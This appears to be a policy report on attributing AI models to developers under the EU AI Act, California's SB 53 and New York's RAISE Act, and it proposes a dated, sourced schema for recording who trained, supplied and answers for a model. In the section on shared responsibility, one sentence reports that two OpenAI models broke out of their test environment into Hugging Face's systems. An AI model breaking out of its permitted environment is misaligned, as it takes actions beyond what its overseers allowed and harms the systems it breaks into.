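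An amendment now gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for supervising an AI system if the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. Exceptions include systems for border management and the courts. When Cursor first offered Grok 4.5 in July, the model came from SpaceXAI, then an unrelated company. SpaceX has owned both companies since August, so the AI Office would now normally supervise a coding product that combines Cursor's software with SpaceXAI's model, even if the product's code had not changed.

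Another amendment strengthens the duties between companies in a supply chain. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system, or substantially changes it, can become the provider of that system. The original provider must then cooperate and supply information. Companies that supply parts for a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its provider covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Authorities will be able to fine companies that neglect these duties, which apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classifies by use, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

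Enforcement against model providers has already begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that by late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Nobody disputes that OpenAI provides GPT and Anthropic provides Claude, so it may be some time before the courts have to settle the harder questions about who counts as a provider.

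### California's test: who did the training

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, assigns duties based on who trains a model, regardless of whose name is on the product. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", meaning a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The person must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. They don't have to own the machines, so a laboratory can't avoid the law by renting chips.

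Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, and has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. A large frontier developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

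The statute defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", whether "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". This covers parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, however many holding companies stand between them. In January 2026 Elon Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, although SpaceX didn't yet own xAI. SpaceX was therefore xAI's affiliate, which would have made xAI a large developer regardless of how little Grok earned.

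An affiliate's revenue counts towards the threshold, so a rich group can't stay below it by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales. The duties apply only to the developer.

SB 53 doesn't define control. A company with 60 per cent of a laboratory's votes clearly has it, but a court would have to decide whether a company with 40 per cent and a veto over the budget does. It is also unclear when a takeover changes a laboratory's size under the law. Suppose a group with $3 billion in revenue buys a laboratory with $20 million in revenue in March 2027. The laboratory becomes large at once if its current affiliates count, but stays small until January 2028 if only the previous year's affiliates do. The wording allows either reading, though the first fits the law's purpose better.

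California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Revenue meets both criteria fairly well if the company publishes its accounts, but compute is hard to verify because outsiders mostly have to estimate it.

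### New York's disclosure statement

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final version has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a federal challenge stops it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* describes both state laws as likely targets of such a challenge, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

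Davis Wright Tremaine also explains that a company isn't a frontier developer if it only uses, deploys, licenses or hosts other companies' models, or builds applications on them. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines "person" to include joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". If two companies each carried out 6 × 10²⁵ operations of a joint training run, neither would pass 10²⁶ alone, but New York could treat them as one developer that had used 1.2 × 10²⁶. SB 53's own list of definitions doesn't include "person", so this argument would be harder to make in California.

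New York's law treats universities differently from the EU's. It exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities for their academic research, and fully exempts the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed research partnership. A Californian university that offered a frontier model in New York would have no such exemption.

New York's main addition to California's law is a disclosure statement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed one with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must list every name the company does business under, its addresses, its owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or someone else takes ownership of the model. The office will publish a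 list of the developers that have filed.

How much a company must disclose about its owners depends on whether its shares trade publicly.

| | Privately held developer or ultimate parent | Publicly traded developer or ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|
| Current owners to list | Everyone with an interest of 5 per cent or more | Everyone with an interest of 50 per cent or more |
| Former owners to list | Everyone with 5 per cent or more in the past five years | None |

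While it remains private, OpenAI would have to name both the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft. Anthropic might not have to name anyone once its shares trade publicly. Its co-founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters but a much smaller share of the company's value, and the Act doesn't specify whether "interest" means votes or value. The same doubt applies to Musk, who has 82.4 per cent of the votes in SpaceX.

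Both the 5 per cent rule and the 50 per cent rule seem to apply to SpaceXAI, which took the name SpaceXSI in the autumn. As a wholly owned subsidiary it is a privately held company, which would bring it under the 5 per cent rule, but its ultimate parent, SpaceX, is publicly traded, which would bring it under the 50 per cent rule. SpaceX would appear in the filing either way, but it is unclear whether SpaceX's own large shareholders would. The office could settle this when it designs the form.

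Only a large frontier developer has to file, but the office can fine "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current statement. The fine is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid costs. The Act does not define a large frontier model. Read literally, the clause could cover a company that only sells the model.

### One model under three laws

Plover is another invented model. Pell, a Californian laboratory with $20 million in revenue, trained Plover with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on chips rented from Brackwater, an unrelated cloud company. Pell gave the finished weights only to Harrow, a software company with $3 billion in revenue. Harrow sells Plover in New York and the EU as Harrow Assist. The same holding company owns Pell and Harrow.

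| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pell, which trained Plover | Provider of the model if it built Plover on its own initiative | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer, and must file |
| Harrow, which sells it | Provider of the model if it ordered Plover; provider of the product in any case | No duties, unless it initiated the training | As in California, but might face fines if Pell hasn't filed |
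| Brackwater, which supplied the chips | No duties for this | No duties for this | No duties for this, but might face fines if it also runs Plover for Harrow |
| The holding company | No duties of its own | Its revenue counts | Its revenue counts, and Pell's filing must name it |
| More than one organisation answers | Pell for the model and Harrow for the product, if Harrow didn't order Plover | Pell and Harrow, if both count as having trained or initiated | As in California, or Pell and Harrow as a group acting in concert |
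| Possibly nobody answers | For the model, on a literal reading, if Harrow didn't order it | For the release report, if Harrow isn't a "third party" | As in California |

The possible gap in the EU comes from requiring one organisation to meet every part of the definition. If Harrow didn't order Plover, Harrow neither developed the model nor had it developed. Pell developed it but never offered it to the public under its own name. The Commission's guidelines close the gap by treating the company that first supplies a model to another company in the EU as its provider, and Pell supplied Plover to Harrow. This works well for unrelated companies, but Pell could argue that passing weights to a sister company isn't placing them on a market, and the guidelines wouldn't bind a court that agreed.

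The gap in California's law comes from the word "deploy", which means making a model available to a third party. A frontier developer must publish a release report when it deploys a model. If Harrow counts as a third party, Pell deployed Plover by handing it over and must publish the report. If a sister company doesn't count, Harrow has deployed Plover but Pell hasn't, and Harrow isn't a frontier developer, so neither has to publish the report. A judge would probably avoid this result, since otherwise any group could escape the duty by selling through another subsidiary. Either way, Pell would need a safety framework and would have to report incidents.

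If Harrow is only Pell's customer, Pell's revenue is $20 million, so it is an ordinary frontier developer with no duty to publish a framework or to file a statement in New York. It would still owe New York a release report and notice of any critical incident. But the clause that lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for later ones, covers only large developers. Pell would therefore face much weaker rules because of who owned its shares, even though the model, the people who trained it and the customers were the same.

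### One answerable organisation, or several?

The case for naming one organisation is largely practical. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, and if three companies shared that duty, each could wait for the others. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum described how, when many people contribute to a computer system, each can point to somebody else, and sometimes nobody accepts the blame. She also criticised software companies for claiming ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for the damage those programs did. A company the law names as the provider can't excuse a missing report by pointing to its supplier.

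A single company can also organise the work internally in a way that a chain of companies like Pell, Harrow and Brackwater can't, because nobody has authority over all three. The EU's code of practice has its signatories divide the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities: oversight, ownership of the risks, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this division. The company must give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power, and its management must supervise this.

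Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argue in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023) that outcomes often depend on several companies working together, and that each can see only part of the supply chain. They call the limit of what a company can see its accountability horizon, and a law that names one company as responsible doesn't help that company see past it.

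In Plover's case, Harrow runs the service and hears from customers, so it would probably learn of an incident first. But New York's 72-hour period starts only when Pell determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to believe it has. Harrow has no duty under the Act to tell Pell, so the state could hear nothing for weeks even if both obeyed the law.

Clear attribution doesn't guarantee prompt reporting either. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems from outside their test environment. Everybody knew whose models they were, but Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

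高 also interviewed Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum, who doubted that regulators could establish a single, clear line of responsibility for AI. Basso thought that companies offering the finished application, companies supplying the underlying technology and governments should share it. This is reasonable, but it was a remark to a journalist and doesn't specify what each party must do. Nissenbaum was worried about precisely this arrangement, in which everyone is responsible.

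Without clear rules, companies will divide the responsibility by contract. Bradford Newman, a lawyer quoted in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, expects developers and their customers to negotiate over who pays for violations, and to end up in court over insurance. The RAISE Act allows such disputes because a large developer can argue under it that somebody else was responsible for any harm. Contracts work fairly well between companies of similar size, but a small firm that buys access to a leading model will usually have to accept the seller's terms, which may leave it responsible for faults that it can't inspect or repair.

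Under the EU's data protection rules, organisations that jointly decide why and how to process personal data are joint controllers. They must agree who does what, but an affected person can exercise their rights against any of them. The AI Act has no equivalent category for joint providers, though one would suit a model like Grok 4.5.

The EU's revised product liability directive covers software and lets an injured person claim full compensation from any one of the companies liable for the same damage. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. If faults in both Plover and Harrow's product caused €600,000 of damage, the victim could recover all of it from Harrow, which could then claim Pell's share from Pell. If Pell had gone bankrupt, Harrow rather than the victim would bear the loss of that share.

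Naming one organisation is better for reports and safety frameworks, because a regulator can tell at once whether it has done its job, but liability for compensation is better shared, so that the victim doesn't have to work out which company's engineers made the mistake. Naming one organisation works only if the others must give it the information it needs, as Article 25 will require for high-risk systems in Europe. New York could fix the problem with Plover by requiring a company that sells a frontier model to tell the developer about a suspected incident within a day. The new office can add reporting requirements, though it isn't clear that it could impose one on Harrow, which isn't a developer under the Act's definitions.

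## What would a stable system of attribution have to record?

New York's disclosure statements will contain a large developer's names, addresses and owners, which is most of what an official needs to contact or fine it. They won't show who trained a particular model or whose base model it started from. A statistician needs those facts, and a safety evaluator may need to know who owned the developer on the day of a release. One record could serve all three if it stored the facts separately so that each user could combine them as needed.

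### Six requirements

| Requirement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Separate roles | Stability AI, which donated computing for Stable Diffusion, looks the same as the people who designed it |
| Permanent identifiers for models and organisations | xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI look like three developers |
| Dates on every relationship | SpaceX gets credit for a model that Cursor released in 2025 |
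| Company links stored apart from model credits | Each time someone buys a developer, staff have to edit the entries for its old models |
| A source and a confidence level for each claim | Cursor's own account looks as solid as a fact that both partners reported |
| A published rule for choosing one headline name | Two charts made from the same data name different companies, and readers can't tell why |

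Models need permanent identifiers, as organisations do. Epoch AI uses a model's name as the key to its table and asks for the best-known name, but developers change and reuse names. handyai lists grok-4.5-latest and grok-build-latest as extra names that programmers could use to reach Grok 4.5. A name ending in "latest" will presumably lead to a newer model eventually, and a test score filed under it would then seem to belong to the wrong model.

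A meaningless code, like a passport number, avoids this problem because nobody has a reason to change it. A fingerprint calculated from the weights would be harder to fake, but outsiders can't calculate one for a model whose weights are private. Converting published weights to another format would also change the fingerprint.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor shows why one date may not be enough. The option dates from April, the agreement to buy from June and the completion from August. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) and Verdict both date the completion to 14 August, but they rely on the same regulatory filing, so they shouldn't count as independent sources.

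An option to buy a company, an agreement to buy it and ownership of it are different links, and only ownership made Cursor a subsidiary. A record of all three, with dates, would have settled the reporters' disagreement about what Cursor's status was on the day Grok 4.5 came out.

Each claim needs its own source because an article can be right about one fact and wrong about the next. NeuronFeed dates the change from xAI to SpaceXAI to 6 July, as better sources do, but wrongly says that Grok 4.5 launched before SpaceX went public. The name formally changed on 6 July, although Cursor was already writing about "SpaceXAI" in May. Tech Jack Solutions sensibly treated the SpaceXAI brand as confirmed but the company structure behind it as unconfirmed.

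### Identifiers for companies

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators introduced the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for a single legal entity, so that they could tell which firms were trading with which. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which runs the system, records each entity's official name and address as Level 1 data and its parent companies as Level 2. It publishes the two levels in separate files. GLEIF's *Level 2 Data* explains that this avoids disrupting people who already use Level 1. An AI database could likewise keep models and company links in separate files, so that if someone bought a developer, staff would change only the company links.

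In this system, an entity's parent is a company that consolidates it in its accounts, which means adding the entity's figures to its own. The direct parent is the lowest company that does this, and the ultimate parent is the highest. According to GLEIF's *ROC Policy on Level 2 Data*, regulators chose an accounting definition because it works for financial and other companies alike, American and international accounting rules have become more similar, and auditors regularly review how companies apply them. A company reports its own parents, and the body that issues its code checks them against public documents where it can. The company may decline to name its parents for certain reasons.

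This definition works well for a wholly owned subsidiary such as Cursor, but it misses some kinds of control that matter under AI laws. SpaceX and xAI were already affiliates under California's SB 53 in January 2026, but no company consolidated both, so parent data could not have connected them. Open Ownership's *Mapping Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation data* points out that the data doesn't identify the people at the end of a chain of ownership. Microsoft's 27 per cent stake in OpenAI would also be missing, because a minority stake doesn't normally lead to consolidation.

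Only about 13 per cent of the ownership entries in Open Ownership's copy of the data (816,443 of 6,150,500) have a start date. That figure overstates the gap, because many entries only record a company's reason for not naming a parent, so they have no relationship whose start could be dated.

### Identifiers for research organisations

The LEI covers only legal entities, so BigScience, the unincorporated workshop behind BLOOM, could not have had one. The Research Organization Registry (ROR) is a broader, free list of organisations involved in research. It gives each organisation a permanent identifier and had nearly 105,000 records (ROR, 2023).

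ROR can list organisations that aren't legal entities, but its *Requesting registry updates* normally excludes internal units of companies and projects that aren't organisations. A laboratory inside a larger organisation can still qualify if it is fairly independent or if papers often cite it without its parent. Google DeepMind would have a good case for inclusion, but BigScience would have a weak one because the workshop lasted a year and ROR wants organisations that endure.

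ROR handles name changes well. When an organisation only changes its name, staff edit the existing record and keep the old name in it. When an organisation closes and another continues its work, they mark the first as inactive and link it to its successor. xAI would have kept one identifier through both renamings. However, ROR's *Data structure* states that the registry doesn't yet distinguish current alternative names from historical ones, so the record wouldn't show what the laboratory was called on 8 July 2026.

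The links between parent and child organisations have no dates either, as the example record in ROR's *Relationships and hierarchies* shows. This matters when somebody uses the links to count the output of a whole family of organisations, as users of The Lens, a search service for patents and papers, can do. A search there for the University of London alone found just over 98,000 works, while one that included its 21 child organisations found more than 780,000. The same kind of search for SpaceX, with an undated link to Cursor, would include every model that Cursor released as an independent company.

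### Vocabularies for who did what

NISO's *CRediT, Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (2022), which many journals use to describe contributions, already separates supplying computing resources (the Resources role) from designing the work (the Methodology and Software roles).

Other CRediT definitions fit AI badly. Funding acquisition means obtaining money, not providing it. Gantry paid Tarn's costs for Heron, the invented telephone model, in return for shares in Tarn. CRediT would credit the funding to whoever at Tarn arranged that deal, not to Gantry. Methodology includes "creation of models", which could mean any scientific model, so two people might disagree about whether it covers training a neural network. CRediT also has no role for supplying a base model, owning the rights, naming the release or being legally responsible. It would be unfair to call these gaps mistakes, because CRediT's designers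 wanted to describe people's contributions to research.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a more general vocabulary called PROV for recording where things come from, including the activities that produced them and the people or organisations involved. *PROV-O* (Lebo, Sahoo and McGuinness, 2013) gives the example of a man called Derek who makes a bar chart of crime figures. The chart "was derived from" a table of data and "was attributed to" Derek, who "acted on behalf of" a newspaper.

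All three relations apply to Heron. Tarn derived the model from Norwick's base, the record attributes it to Tarn, and Tarn acted on behalf of Halden, which had ordered the model. PROV calls the third relation delegation, which suits a commissioned model. In one W3C example, a researcher acts on behalf of a funder under a contract. Halden was Tarn's customer, not its funder, but their contract could create the same kind of link.

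Attribution is less precise. In PROV, it links a thing to someone associated with the activity that produced it, without specifying the activity. Gantry supplied the computers for training, so an attribution to Gantry would arguably be as valid as one to Tarn. To distinguish their contributions, someone compiling a database has to describe the training as an activity and give each organisation a role in it. PROV allows this, but Lebo and colleagues leave users to define the roles, so two databases could both follow PROV and still have roles that don't match.

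PROV doesn't settle who is responsible, either. W3C describes a student acting for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university, and adds that "we do not say explicitly who bears responsibility and to what degree". Leaving this open is right for a record of facts, because a change in statute can change who is responsible even if nobody changes the model.

The bundle, a named set of statements with its own author and date, may be the most useful part of PROV for disputed models. A compiler could put Cursor's account of Grok 4.5 in one bundle and SpaceXAI's in another, then combine them in a third that cites both, without overwriting either account.

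### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. Companies use it, for example, to find which of their products contain faulty code. Two standards for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models.

SPDX (2024) includes the identities of creators, suppliers and distributors. OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0* has a field for where or whom an item "originally came" from. That field can hold any number of names, but the supplier field can hold only one. The supplier field is compulsory for AI models, according to ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, so a complete entry has exactly one supplier.

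In July 2026 a customer could get Grok 4.5 directly from SpaceXAI or inside Cursor's product, so two accurate bills of materials could name different suppliers. Supplier names are fine for tracing the copy a particular customer received, but they would be a poor way to count developers. The field for origins is better suited to counting, but it doesn't distinguish an organisation that trained the model from one that only provided data.

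CycloneDX has separate fields for the manufacturer and the supplier. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* notes that the supplier may be a distributor or repackager. Having both fields would help with accounts such as lmstudio-community, which republishes other developers' models on Hugging Face. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* defines a manufacturer as an entity that "develops and produces" goods, including virtual ones. Under that definition, Heron's manufacturer is probably Tarn, though Halden could argue that it produced the model by ordering it and putting it on sale.

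A CycloneDX file can also include a pedigree, which lists the components that another component was made from. According to the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree*, a pedigree can include variants whose exact relation to the component is unknown. That would have suited Composer 2 during the few hours when a suggestive internal name was the only evidence outsiders had. In CycloneDX's own example, the ancestor of a text-to-speech model has a name, a version and a link to its model card, but no publisher. The format allows one there, so a company could easily add it.

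Both standards have a weakness as evidence because companies usually fill in the lists for their own products. A company that wants to hide its base model can leave the pedigree empty.

### A proposed schema

This report combines these standards into the schema below, which no standards body or dataset has adopted. The schema has six kinds of row.

| Kind of row | Contents | Closest existing model |
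|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Permanent code; whether it is a legal entity, laboratory or consortium; LEI and ROR codes, if any | LEI and ROR |
| Name | Code of the organisation or model, name, first and last dates | ROR, with dates added |
| Company link | Two organisations, kind of link, first and last dates | LEI parent data, with minority stakes and options added |
| Model | Permanent code, release date | Epoch AI, with a code in place of the name |
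| Contribution | Model, organisation, role, part of the work | CRediT and PROV |
| Derivation | Model, base model, part inherited, share of the compute | PROV and CycloneDX |

A laboratory needs its own code because it can outlast the company it belongs to. For example, X.AI Holdings LLC succeeded X.AI Holdings Corp., but the same laboratory kept training Grok. The roles to record are the eight from the Heron example, plus supplying data.

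Every row also has a source, the date the compiler added it and a confidence level. Epoch AI's confidence levels for compute, such as "right within a factor of 3", make no sense for the name of an organisation, so four simpler levels would be enough.

- **Confirmed**: an official filing or direct evidence supports the claim, or parties with different interests agree on it.
- **Stated**: one party or its partner made the claim, and nobody has disputed it.
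- **Inferred**: the compiler worked it out.
- **Unknown**: the compiler looked and found nothing.

A missing row would mean that nobody has looked yet, which avoids the ambiguity of a blank in Epoch AI's base-model field.

Companies will try to influence any record that affects their reputation. A firm that only lent its brand might call a project joint, and its partner might agree in return for a discount, so two partners' agreement isn't enough for "confirmed" unless their interests differ on that point. Who can edit the record also matters. Anyone may ask ROR for a change, but its curators and an advisory board decide, partly because the people it consulted couldn't agree that organisations should control their own records. Approved changes usually take four to six weeks to appear, which would be too slow for a new AI model. Compilers could instead add provisional rows at once and let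 a board review the disputed ones.

#### Choosing one name

A chart often has space for only one name, so each model's record needs a default developer. ROR stopped choosing a "primary" name for each organisation because it found these decisions subjective and often biased towards English, but it still gives every record exactly one display name, since many users' software needs a default. The following rule would provide a similar default for models.

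1. List the organisations that had a designing or training role, with the names they used on the release date.
2. If there is only one, use it.
3. If there are several, use the one that could have stopped the release, provided that the record shows which one it was.
4. Otherwise, print all the names, or "Joint" if there is space for only one.

If the model has a known base, the base's name follows in brackets. Megatron-Turing NLG would appear as "Microsoft and Nvidia", because neither was clearly the leader. A company that loses out at the third step may dislike the result, but it can see which row to challenge.

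### Records for Grok 4.5 and Composer 2

The record for Grok 4.5 has a release date of 8 July 2026 and these contributions.

| Role | Organisation | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the architecture | Unknown | None found | Unknown |
| Designing the data mix and practice problems | Cursor | Cursor | Stated |
| Training | SpaceXAI | Both companies | Confirmed |
| Training | Cursor, share unknown | Cursor, and SpaceX before the release | Stated |
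| Supplying data | Cursor, among others | Both companies | Confirmed |
| Supplying a base model | Nobody | Cursor, in May, without naming the model | Inferred |
| Supplying computers | SpaceXAI | Both companies | Confirmed |
| Funding | Split unknown | None found | Unknown |
| Owning the rights | Unknown | None found | Unknown |
| Naming | SpaceXAI | The release itself | Confirmed |
| Answering in EU law | SpaceXAI | The Act's definition of a provider | Inferred |

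SpaceXAI's training role is confirmed because Cursor also reported it and had no reason to exaggerate its partner's work. Cursor's role remains "stated", even though SpaceX used the word "jointly", because both companies had reasons to exaggerate it.

The legal role needs its own start date. Axios reported that Grok 4.5 was not yet available in the EU on its release day, so SpaceXAI would normally have become its provider there only when it made the model available. A compiler who used the release date for that role would unintentionally claim that SpaceXAI was already the model's legal provider in the EU on that day.

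Composer 2 came out on 19 March 2026.

| Role | Organisation | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the further training | Cursor | *Composer 2 Technical Report* | Stated |
| Further training | Cursor | *Composer 2 Technical Report* | Stated |
| Supplying the base model, Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | Cursor, Moonshot and an outside developer | Confirmed |
| Supplying data | Unknown | None found | Unknown |
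| Supplying computers for practice attempts | Fireworks AI | Cursor | Stated |
| Funding | Cursor | Cursor ran the project | Inferred |
| Owning the rights | Unknown, because Cursor's terms with Moonshot are private | None found | Unknown |
| Naming | Cursor | The release itself | Confirmed |
| Answering in EU law | Cursor | Cursor's compute figures and the Commission's one-third test | Inferred |

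The derivation row for Composer 2 would list Kimi K2.5 and give its share of the compute as about a quarter, on Cursor's figures. It would also need a note on which parts Cursor inherited. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes extra layers that let the model answer faster by predicting several tokens at once. Cursor trained these layers from scratch to imitate the main model's predictions, so this small part of Composer 2 has no weights from Kimi, although the model it learned from did. The same field could record the opposite case, such as the model for which the Korean developer Naver borrowed only the part that processes pictures.

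The rows marked unknown are arguably the most interesting, and no schema can force SpaceXAI to publish how much of the pretraining Cursor did. But those rows give an evaluator a list of questions to ask, and the companies could answer some of them with little harm to themselves. For example, who owns the rights to Grok 4.5 isn't a trade secret in the way that its training data is. For facts that are sensitive, a regulator could keep the answers confidential and publish only that it has them.

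The dates when the organisations changed names and owners go in a separate table. Lab A is the laboratory that Musk founded as xAI, and Company B is Anysphere, which made Cursor.

| Organisation | Fact | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | Called xAI | 2023 | 6 July 2026 |
| Lab A | Called SpaceXAI | 6 July 2026 | October 2026 |
| Lab A | Called SpaceXSI | October 2026 | |
| Lab A | Part of the SpaceX group | 2 February 2026 | |
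| Company B | Sold its product as Cursor | 2023 | 30 November 2026 |
| Company B | SpaceX had an option to buy it | April 2026 | 16 June 2026 |
| Company B | SpaceX had agreed to buy it | 16 June 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
| Company B | Part of the SpaceX group | 14 August 2026 | |

Company B keeps its code after the purchase. In the June filing that Tesla Oracle reproduces, a temporary SpaceX company merges into Cursor, which survives as a wholly owned subsidiary. If Cursor had instead merged into SpaceX and ceased to exist, the compiler would have closed Cursor's record and named a successor.

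### Three counts from the same record

To count by developer at release, a compiler applies either full or fractional counting to the organisations with a design or training role. To count by current parent, the compiler follows each organisation's open links to the top of its group, removes duplicates and then assigns the credits.

| | Developer at release | Current parent, December 2026 | Fractional, at release |
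|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 2 | | 1.5 |
| SpaceXAI | 1 | | 0.5 |
| SpaceX | | 2 | |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The order of the steps matters for the parent count. If someone replaced "Cursor" and "SpaceXAI" with "SpaceX" in the first column and then added up the credits, SpaceX would have three for two models.

Readers who disagree with a judgement can also change it and count again. If they doubt that Cursor did more than supply data for Grok 4.5, they can ignore Cursor's designing and training rows for that model, which leaves Cursor and SpaceXAI with one model each. Readers who think the maker of a base model deserves a share can include Moonshot, which changes the fractional count to 1 for Cursor and 0.5 each for SpaceXAI and Moonshot. If the record had only a single organisation field, they would have to research both models again.

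The headline rule gives "Cursor (Kimi K2.5)" for Composer 2 and "SpaceXAI" for Grok 4.5. The second choice depends on the inference that SpaceXAI could probably have stopped the release, so a careful chart-maker would add a footnote naming Cursor.

### When the facts change

A renaming is the easiest test of such a system. When SpaceXAI became SpaceXSI, whoever maintained the records would have added the new name with its start date and given the old name an end date. The records of contributions to Grok 4.5 would not have needed editing, because they identify Lab A by its code rather than its name. A chart of developers at release would still show "SpaceXAI", while a directory of current addresses would show "SpaceXSI".

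Recording the purchase of Cursor also requires only a new link. On 1 August 2026, a count by current parent would have credited SpaceX with one of the two models and Cursor with both. From 14 August, the same count credits SpaceX with both and Cursor with none. Anyone can still reproduce the earlier result by selecting the links that were open on 1 August.

Links can also form chains. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reports that Firetiger joined Cursor on 13 August, one day before Cursor joined SpaceX. Whoever compiles the record would enter Firetiger's link to Cursor, and the software would derive that Firetiger became part of the SpaceX group the next day.

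Mergers between laboratories are harder because someone has to decide whether the result is a new organisation. Google DeepMind could be a continuation of DeepMind, or a new laboratory with DeepMind and Google Brain as predecessors. The second is more accurate, since Brain was too large to treat as an addition to DeepMind. Reasonable people might still choose the first, but a schema can attribute AlphaFold 2 to the original London laboratory either way.

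The record of a newly disclosed base model needs two dates, one for when the fact became true and one for when the compiler learned of it. On the morning of Composer 2's release, the compiler would have listed its base model as "unknown". A few hours later the compiler would have added Kimi K2.5, with a note that the relationship had existed since the release. The new row would leave the old credits to Cursor unchanged, but a list of American products built on Chinese models would correctly gain an entry. A researcher who wants to check an older version of the list can leave out rows added after that version was published.

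Mistakes need similar treatment. A compiler who followed Axios in treating the purchase as complete, and so recorded SpaceX as Cursor's owner from 8 July, should mark that row as withdrawn and add another with the right date. ROR similarly distinguishes an "inactive" organisation, which has stopped working, from a "withdrawn" record, which somebody created in error. The wrong row should stay, although deleting it would be simpler, because it explains why a chart from July treated Cursor as part of SpaceX.

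None of these events requires anyone to rewrite an old credit, though the compiler does have to close some rows and withdraw others. Most of the work is in noticing the events. GLEIF's system rechecks each company's details once a year, so it would have missed several of the changes at xAI and Cursor for months unless the companies reported them. ROR warns that more detailed records are harder to maintain and harder to match with the names in papers.

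Storing company links separately saves some of this labour, because one new row covers every model a developer has made. The contribution rows still take a lot of work. If each full record took three hours of reading, one person would need about seven and a half weeks to cover the 95 notable models of 2025, which a research group could manage. Covering all 3,731 models in Epoch AI's database would take more than six years. It would be better to give every model a code, a release date and its named developers, and to complete the other rows only for joint, commissioned and derived models that people are likely to argue about.
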